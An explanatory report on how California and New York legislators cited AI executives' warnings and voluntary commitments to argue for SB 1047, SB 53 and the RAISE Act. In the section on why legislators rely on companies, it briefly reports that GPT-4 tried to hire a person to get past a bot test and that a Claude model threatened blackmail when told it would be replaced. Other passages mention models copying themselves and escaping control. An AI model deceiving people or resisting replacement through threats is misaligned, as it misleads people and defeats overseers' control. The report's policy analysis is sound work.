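# How state legislators used AI executives' own warnings to argue for frontier AI laws

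## What are the three bills, and why do executives' words matter to them?

On 31 July 2025, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores issued a press release headed "Sam Altman is Right" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that AI was becoming more capable of helping to create biological threats. The two legislators cited his warning as a reason to enact their AI safety bill, the RAISE Act.

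The RAISE Act is one of three state bills from 2024 and 2025 that sought to put legal duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. The other two, SB 1047 and SB 53, came from California. All three deal with a narrow class of harm: mass casualties, or at least hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, caused for example by a model that helps someone make a weapon or carries out a cyberattack. Supporters of each bill argued in part from the statements of industry leaders, who had said the technology could cause a catastrophe, asked governments for rules, and promised to test their models for danger. SB 1047 failed, while the other two became law in weaker forms than first proposed.

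### The bills and their forerunner

California's effort began in September 2023 with SB 294, an outline by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do and invites comment but cannot move through the normal process in that form. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Wiener's office described a scheme under which frontier AI companies would test their models, disclose their safety plans to a reviewing body and face strong liability for foreseeable harm. The office was already citing the technology's creators, who it said were "actively warning the rest of society about these risks".

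Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes; or something comparably grave. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued. According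 to Maria Bustamante's chronology, the Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved that version 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) to its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

SB 53, also Wiener's, followed in January 2025. It is a transparency law that makes developers publish what they do about severe risks but does not set the level of safety they must reach. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Developers must report critical safety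 incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects certain employee whistleblowers. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the earlier veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

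New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both houses on 12 June 2025, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). As passed, it required the largest developers to adopt a safety and security protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law drops the ban on releasing such models but keeps the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

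### Frontier models and the number 10^26

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the spring of 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act classify foundation models as frontier models based on the amount of computing used to train them. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

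The cut-off is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations. The figure is a total for the whole training process, not a speed, though the Assembly committee's staff mistakenly described it in 2025 as operations "per second". SB 1047 covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of a training run that size at more than $100 million.

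The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted Wiener's reasons for basing the threshold on computing. He argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing used to train them, although performance on any one task is harder to foresee. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, and tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. A model trained with ten times as many operations might have such capabilities, and nobody could rule that out without testing it. He therefore treated 10^26 operations as the point at which testing became prudent. On this reasoning, crossing the threshold obliges the developer to test the model but does not show that the model is dangerous.

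The threshold also had practical advantages. Companies already knew the number because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used it for federal reporting. A developer can also estimate how much computing it will use before training starts, but can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also counts operations, with a lower default threshold of 10^25.

Industry groups attacked the measure from the start. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The first objection has merit, because if training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it. Drafters responded by adding other tests and ways to update the threshold. The final SB 1047 also required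 a training cost above $100 million and let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, though only the legislature can make them.

### From bill to law in Sacramento and Albany

In California a bill goes first to committees in the house where it began. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of what the bill would do, its background, and who supports and opposes it. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists eleven of these analyses between the end of March and the end of August 2024. Such analyses are one of the main ways an executive's remark enters a legislature's record. The Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis of SB 1047 quoted the Statement on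 AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration from 2023 that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories.

After a bill clears its committees, the full house votes on it, and the other house then repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again. The last stage can move very fast. SB 53 was last amended on 5 September 2025, an Assembly committee heard it on 11 September, and the Senate gave its final approval two days later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) cautions that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions. Once both houses approve a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote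 in each house, but it did not override the veto of SB 1047.

New York's procedure differs after a bill passes both houses. The bill can wait for months before it goes to the governor; the RAISE Act passed in June and reached Hochul on 9 December. Besides signing or vetoing a bill, the governor can use a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor negotiates changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, signs the original bill, and relies on the legislature to pass a second bill containing the changes. These can be technical corrections or a complete rewrite.

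Governor Hochul and New York legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in negotiations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the talks with a text almost identical to SB 53, and that the legislators bargained some of their own provisions back in. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the article of law that the first bill had created. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Until then, the law on the books was a version that she and the sponsors had already agreed to discard. Descriptions of "the RAISE Act" from 2025 therefore often concern duties that no company will ever have to meet.

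The two states also use the word "sponsor" differently. In New York the sponsor is the legislator who carries the bill, so Gounardes and Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. In California that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill and often helps to develop it. SB 1047's author was Wiener, and its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. For SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project under the heading "Source". Some bill-tracking websites call California's legislators sponsors too. The distinction matters here because the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047, had published the statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed.

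Federal law could preempt, or displace, both states' laws. In 2024, Wiener's office cited paralysis in Congress as one reason for California to act, and Congress had still not settled on national standards when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws a week earlier. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws they judge to obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the firm's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Both laws accommodate some federal regulation by letting state officials designate federal incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as the state's own, which a developer may then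 follow instead.

### Why legislators lean on what companies say

State legislatures employ few people who could test a frontier model or judge somebody else's test of one. One sign of this shortage is that the first version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government, whose tasks included giving the legislature technical help with AI bills on request. Wiener later removed the division. The Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the bill's author to explain why 10^26 was the right threshold.

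Even a larger staff would have lacked most of the evidence, because the companies hold it. They know how they trained a model, what it could do before they added safeguards, and which internal tests it failed. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, concluded that the leading laboratories have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Universities cannot easily produce this evidence themselves, because they lack the computing power to do research on the same scale.

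In their 2025 analysis of SB 53, Assembly committee staff described four recent experiments to illustrate the risk of models escaping human control. Two came from documents that developers had published about their own products. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a person to get past a test meant to block bots, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had threatened blackmail when told that it would soon be replaced. Outside researchers conducted the other two experiments. Legislators therefore do not depend wholly on the companies for evidence, but outside researchers mostly study models that a company has chosen to make available.

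The kind of harm at issue makes this dependence worse. Legislatures can consult decades of statistics on car accidents, but no AI model had caused a catastrophe of the sort these bills describe. The case for acting therefore rested on experiments and forecasts, and how persuasive a forecast is depends on who makes it. A chief executive who warns about the company's own product has inside knowledge and, apparently, a commercial reason to keep quiet. This is the basis of the appeal to warnings, the argument that a danger is real enough to regulate because the people building the technology say so.

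Companies' promises supported a different argument from executives' warnings. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office noted that several large developers had already made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and safety testing, and presented the bill's duties as consistent with industry best practices. This is the appeal to commitments, the argument that a law is reasonable if it asks only for what companies have already pledged. A company that had publicly asked for regulation and then lobbied against a particular bill could also be accused of inconsistency.

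The working group also drew a lesson from companies' control of the evidence, citing the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. Legislators who rely on executives' voluntary warnings learn only about the concerns those executives choose to make public. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

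## What had AI executives said and promised before SB 1047?

Most of the executives' statements that mattered in the SB 1047 debate date from the first seven months of 2023, before the bill was introduced. Altman and Amodei testified to the same US Senate subcommittee ten weeks apart, and both signed the Statement on AI Risk between the two hearings. Their companies made two sets of promises, to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The executives sometimes described different dangers, and they did not always ask for a law.

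### Altman's interview and Senate testimony

Altman made his earliest and bluntest remark in a January 2023 interview, when he was describing the best and worst futures he could imagine for AI. He said the good case was so good that anyone who described it would sound crazy, and the bad case was "like lights out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, an article in Fortune, put that phrase in the headline. The headline left out the nearer worry that Altman raised immediately afterward, "an accidental misuse case in the short-term", which appears in a longer excerpt in the newsletter Smoking Robot. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he added that he wanted much more work on safety and alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend. In these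 passages he gave no probability for the bad case, and the remedy he named was research.

Altman was more specific about remedies and vaguer about the danger when he testified under oath on 16 May 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and he never used the word "extinction". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that senators had to press him for a worst case. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an older statement in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman spoke optimistically about employment. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said that Altman had still not named his worst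 fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

Later that morning he named particular risks. He said one of his greatest concerns was that models could manipulate people and spread disinformation in individual conversations, with an election due the following year. He suggested stricter rules for any model that could help create "novel biological agents". He also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

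Altman made his fullest proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would impose if they ruled for a day. He first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. He had already agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

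Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans, and not for "what these models are capable of today." When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing used to train a model, though regulators would have to adjust the level as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. SB 1047 used a computing threshold nine months later and ran into the problem he had described. Altman also wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. He told the senators that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google, but conceded that a smaller model could still do great harm.

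He was less sure about liability. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about a new right for injured people to sue AI companies, Altman wondered whether they could already sue, then agreed that clearer laws would be good. Altman (2023) was more careful in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers of 22 June. He wrote that responsibility should fall on developers, businesses that build on their models and users, according to what each controls. He warned that overly strict rules might lead companies to censor their products heavily, and that overly lax ones would let a company profit at society's expense.

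Altman repeated his support for licensing in his written answers after the hearing. He wrote that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He compared this with the licensing of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that regulators could require licence holders to assess risks before release. He left open how to define the models concerned and how to avoid burdening small firms.

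Altman discussed federal and international regulation. His opening statement referred to what "the U.S. Government might consider", and his written answers concern laws that Congress might pass. He also wanted the United States to lead in setting international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Marcus was the only witness to bring up state law. He warned that if Missouri and California had different rules, companies might have to train a separate model for each at great expense. Altman spoke next and said he wanted to "echo support for what Mr. Marcus said", but he went on to talk about global coordination, so the remark is too slight to count as a position on state regulation.

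He did not speak for the whole industry. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the senators that she did not think a new agency was necessary and argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Still, Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal sensed that the witnesses' willingness was genuine, but he remarked near the end of the hearing that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". Supporters of SB 1047 later made much the same complaint about OpenAI.

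### The Statement on AI Risk

Two weeks after Altman's appearance, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the statement is one sentence, shorter than its preamble. The signatories wrote that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and they put it beside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion.

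Besides Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and executives from Microsoft and Google. No leader of Meta had signed. Many signatories had no company to promote, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The organisers verified each signature by email or personal contact.

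The signatories agreed to very little, however. The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no account of how it might happen. It also leaves out who should reduce the risk. It mentions no law, agency or country, and "global" is the only hint of jurisdiction. A person could sign it and favour an international treaty, a state law or just more research. The press release's headline went further than the statement by placing the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", since the signatories had compared priorities and not the size of the risks. In the same release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions, but nobody else had signed those remarks.

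Eight weeks later, Amodei gave the Senate a still milder account of the statement he had signed. He said it stressed risks that humanity "should not neglect", a weaker claim than calling them a global priority. He described those risks as "at least potentially real", but thought them too abstract and distant for legislators to tackle directly. He advised starting with more imminent dangers and treating those as practice.

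### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

The imminent danger Amodei had in mind was biological. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, prepared for a 25 July hearing of the same subcommittee, Amodei (2023) grouped AI's risks by when they would arise. Bias, misinformation and privacy breaches were already present. He placed a second group two to three years away, when AI would be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Loss of control over highly autonomous systems was further off.

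Amodei based the forecast partly on a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether current models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which require specialist expertise and cannot be found in textbooks or on Google. The models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". To extrapolate from there, he estimated that the number of chips used to train a leading model was growing by two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the largest models was growing by roughly six to twenty times a year.

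On that basis he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The claim concerns how many people would have the technical ability to carry out an attack, not whether one would occur. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version that lacks the condition, in which Amodei went on to call the risk "a grave threat to U.S. national security".

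Outsiders could check the trend in computing more easily than the study, whose findings Amodei described only "at a very coarse level of detail" while offering senators private briefings. Secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to make a weapon, but it meant that the public had to take the most important part of the evidence on trust. It also left the public without an explanation of why growth in computing, which makes models more capable in general, would enable them to master the particular tasks they had been failing.

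Amodei recommended that Congress do three things. First, it should protect the AI supply chain, from chip-making machinery to trained models, and hold frontier developers to strict cybersecurity standards. Second, it should require new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, much as regulators do with cars and aircraft. Third, it should fund research on measurement, because the science of testing was in its infancy. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency responsible for measurement standards, oversee the testing. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

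In substance, Amodei's proposal came closer to SB 1047 than anything else an executive had said by then, since it combined security against theft with a bar on releasing models that failed safety tests. It was stricter than the California bill in requiring models to meet set standards before release, whereas the bill mostly left developers to write their own protocols and take reasonable care. But all his proposals were for the federal government, and some of them, such as controlling exports of chip-making equipment, were beyond any state's power.

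### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Amodei told the senators that legislation could go further than the voluntary commitments that Anthropic and six other companies had made four days earlier. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the others as Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta made the commitments even though its leaders had not signed the Statement on AI Risk.

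The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, some much firmer than others. The most definite ones are about testing and disclosure. Before every major public release of a new model covered by the commitments, the companies would carry out red-teaming (attacking their own system to find its faults) with help from independent experts. They would check whether the model made it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could assist cyberattacks and whether it could copy itself. They would publish a report on the model's capabilities, limits and safety evaluations, leaving out details too dangerous to disclose. They would also restrict access to unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it.

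Other commitments were looser. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and governments, offer rewards to outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to "prioritize" research on bias and privacy and to build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The text limited what anyone could hold the companies to. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to test their models and report the results, but not to withhold a model that did badly. The text set no deadlines and provided for no inspector and no penalty if a company broke its promises.

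The White House called the companies' commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The companies intended to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. The administration promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, which suggests Congress, but the wording does not exclude state regulations.

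Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, companies promised to stop if a model proved too dangerous, a commitment missing from the White House list. The promise is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. More organisations joined over the following months.

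Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. According to the summary in the Longterm Wiki, the framework had to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* says the promise applied where a company could not mitigate the risks. This commitment is stronger than anything in the White House text, and it resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The important difference is that the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, while the bill would have allowed the Attorney General to ask a court whether a developer had gone too far.

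Infosecurity Magazine reported that the thresholds promised in the Seoul text would be decided in France, which hosted the next summit in February 2025. The legislature and Newsom both decided on SB 1047 before then, so they had to judge promises that were not yet due.

There was some evidence of how developers had handled an earlier commitment. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide this access. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the first six months, so it shows delay rather than refusal. But developers faced no penalty for delaying, and the Seoul commitments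 were voluntary too. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry whether it would push for mandatory rules, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

The table sets the statements and promises side by side, in order of date.

| Statement | Risk asserted | Action requested or promised | Level of government named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's "lights out" interview, January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" in the worst case; accidental misuse in the short term | More research on safety and alignment | None |
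| Altman's Senate testimony, 16 May 2023, and written answers, 22 June 2023 | "Significant harm to the world"; manipulation of voters, new biological agents, models that copy themselves | A licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits; registration and disclosure for future models | Federal, with international standards |
| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | Human extinction | Treat reducing the risk as a global priority | None; "global" only |
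| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and loss of privacy | Test new models, publish reports, protect model weights; no deadline or penalty | Federal administration; the companies did not specify whose regulations would replace the commitments |
| Amodei's Senate testimony, 25 July 2023 | Wider ability to mount a large biological attack within two to three years, without guardrails | Secure the supply chain, require models to pass safety tests, fund research on measurement | Federal |
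| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | "Intolerable" risks, which each company was to define | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model beyond its thresholds; no penalty | British and South Korean governments as hosts; no regulator |

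## How did supporters of SB 1047 use those statements?

Supporters of SB 1047 quoted the executives mostly in writing and for different purposes. Committee staff cited the warnings as evidence of danger. Senator Wiener relied far more on the companies' promises to test their models than on the warnings. In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees quoted Altman to accuse the company of opposing the bill in bad faith.

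### Warnings as evidence of danger

In their analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee first cited a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." Staff then quoted the Statement on AI Risk and listed Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever among its signatories. They concluded that although the future was unclear, "the need to respond to these potential harms now is evident".

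Ten pages later, staff used the Statement to answer Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill. The group had complained that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". Staff replied that this view contradicted "the very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics". They quoted the Statement again, then added endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

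The reply was partly fair. A trade group cannot easily call a danger imaginary when the heads of the leading companies have signed a warning about it. But the signatures show only that well-informed people disagreed with Chamber of Progress, not that those people were right. Staff also cited two kinds of support together without distinguishing them. Hinton and Bengio had endorsed SB 1047, whereas Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement that doesn't mention any law.

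The Center for AI Safety, which had published the Statement, also had a stake in the bill because its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, co-sponsored it, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. In its letter of support, which staff reproduced, the centre cited the Statement and acknowledged organising it. This does not make the signatures less genuine, since the executives signed months before Wiener published even an outline of the bill. But it meant that a legislator who read the Senate analysis would have read the same sentence three times, in the staff's history of the issue, in their answer to Chamber of Progress and in the sponsor's letter.

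The sentence reached the Assembly the same way. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection copied the Senate passage, including the list of signatories. They credited the Senate committee and said they did not want to repeat its work. Their analysis therefore does not independently confirm that the Statement mattered to legislators or that anyone had checked its claim.

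The centre's letter also quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR thought developers now needed to carefully check systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4, because it was "no longer obvious" that such systems would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This evidence was closer to the bill's subject, because SB 1047 would cover models of that class.

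The appeal to warnings in these documents has the following steps:

1. The heads of leading AI companies know more than most outsiders about what the technology can do.
2. They have said that it could cause a catastrophe.
3. When people with that knowledge warn of a catastrophe, the danger is real enough to regulate.
4. Therefore the danger is real enough to regulate.

Staff documented the warnings, and the executives plausibly knew more than others. But staff did not show that a warning from an informed person means the danger is real. They gave the signatories' job titles and scientific standing but did not explain how the executives had reached their view. The conclusion is also too general to favour SB 1047 over any other form of regulation.

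Wiener's own claims about the danger were much milder than the Statement's. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote on 20 May that even the most powerful current models lacked hazardous capabilities. He thought the next generation would probably lack them too, and allowed that frontier models might never acquire them. For the view that future models could soon become dangerous, he cited the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and "the godfather of AI himself", and he named no executive. On this account, models should be tested because nobody knows what larger ones will be able to do, and this case for the bill does not depend on anyone's forecast of extinction. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, similarly told KQED that people could support the bill without finding the most extreme scenarios plausible,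 and pointed to cyberattacks on infrastructure and to biological weapons.

At the April hearing, the senators' doubts were about whether California could regulate AI effectively, not whether the danger was real. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Senator Dave Min worried that the state could not pay for regulators who understood the technology. Senator Roger Niello thought that one state's rules would achieve little if the rest of the world did nothing, but he already believed in the risk. He recalled the murderous computer in the film *2001* and said that it had "seemed fanciful then, but it's real". Wiener answered both men without quoting an executive, and a warning from Altman or Amodei would not have addressed either objection. He told Min that the bill did not ask the state to manage AI closely, and told Niello that California's concentration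 of AI companies gave it unusual influence.

### Employees as witnesses

The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis of 18 June by quoting an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published earlier that month. The letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". As evidence, the signatories noted that AI companies "themselves have acknowledged these risks". They also gave a reason not to leave safety to the companies, which they said had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

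Committee staff repeated the phrase about extinction when they described the amended bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight". Fourteen pages into the analysis, they gave their own, milder estimate of the danger. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and acknowledged that models ten times larger might be harmless.

The Right to Warn letter asked companies to adopt principles of openness and did not mention any California bill. It best supports SB 1047's whistleblower protection, which would have stopped developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. Opponents rarely addressed that protection. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about it in long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

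The letter offered little evidence of danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. The employees said this was because OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Such agreements would explain the lack of detail, but legislators still could not learn from the letter what the employees had seen.

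On 9 September 2024, with SB 1047 on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged him in a letter to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Hinton among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

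This letter was better evidence for SB 1047 than the Statement on AI Risk because its signatories endorsed the bill itself and named harms it covered. Some also had direct experience of the work they said was feasible. The current OpenAI employees who signed were contradicting their employer, which opposed the bill. Still, the 120 signatories included people who had already left their companies as well as people who risked annoying an employer, and they were a small share of those who have worked at the four companies.

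### Promises as a measure of what is reasonable

Wiener preferred to argue that SB 1047 would require companies to do what they had already said they would do. The Senate committee's staff made the same case in April. They quoted the White House commitments at length and wrote that the companies the bill would regulate had "committed to implementing similar safeguards". They also cited Altman's written testimony to the US Senate, in which he called it "vital" for developers of the most powerful models to meet appropriate safety requirements, including testing before release. They included his account of the six months OpenAI had spent evaluating and improving GPT-4.

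Here, staff supported the case for safety testing by citing Altman's testimony as an example of good practice. The passage they chose does not mention catastrophe, and they did not note alongside it that his main request to Congress was for a licensing agency. Wiener had reason to avoid that proposal. In his May letter, he listed a licence requirement among the ideas from "major voices in the AI space" that he had personally rejected, and he assured senators at the April hearing that the bill contained no such requirement.

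In June, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Staff had no means of checking that claim. The analysis also includes a statement by Wiener about AI's benefits for medicine and wildfire forecasting, and about the harm from letting earlier technologies grow unchecked. His statement cites no executives or commitments.

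Wiener made this argument most insistently on 1 July, in a letter to two of the bill's leading critics, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he told them four times that the large AI laboratories had already committed to safety measures or testing. He named only Bengio and Hinton when citing people on the danger itself. Neither firm had joined the White House commitments, so he had no promise of theirs to quote. Both firms said they feared for start-ups, and he could answer that the bill's duties fell on large companies that had already agreed to do the testing.

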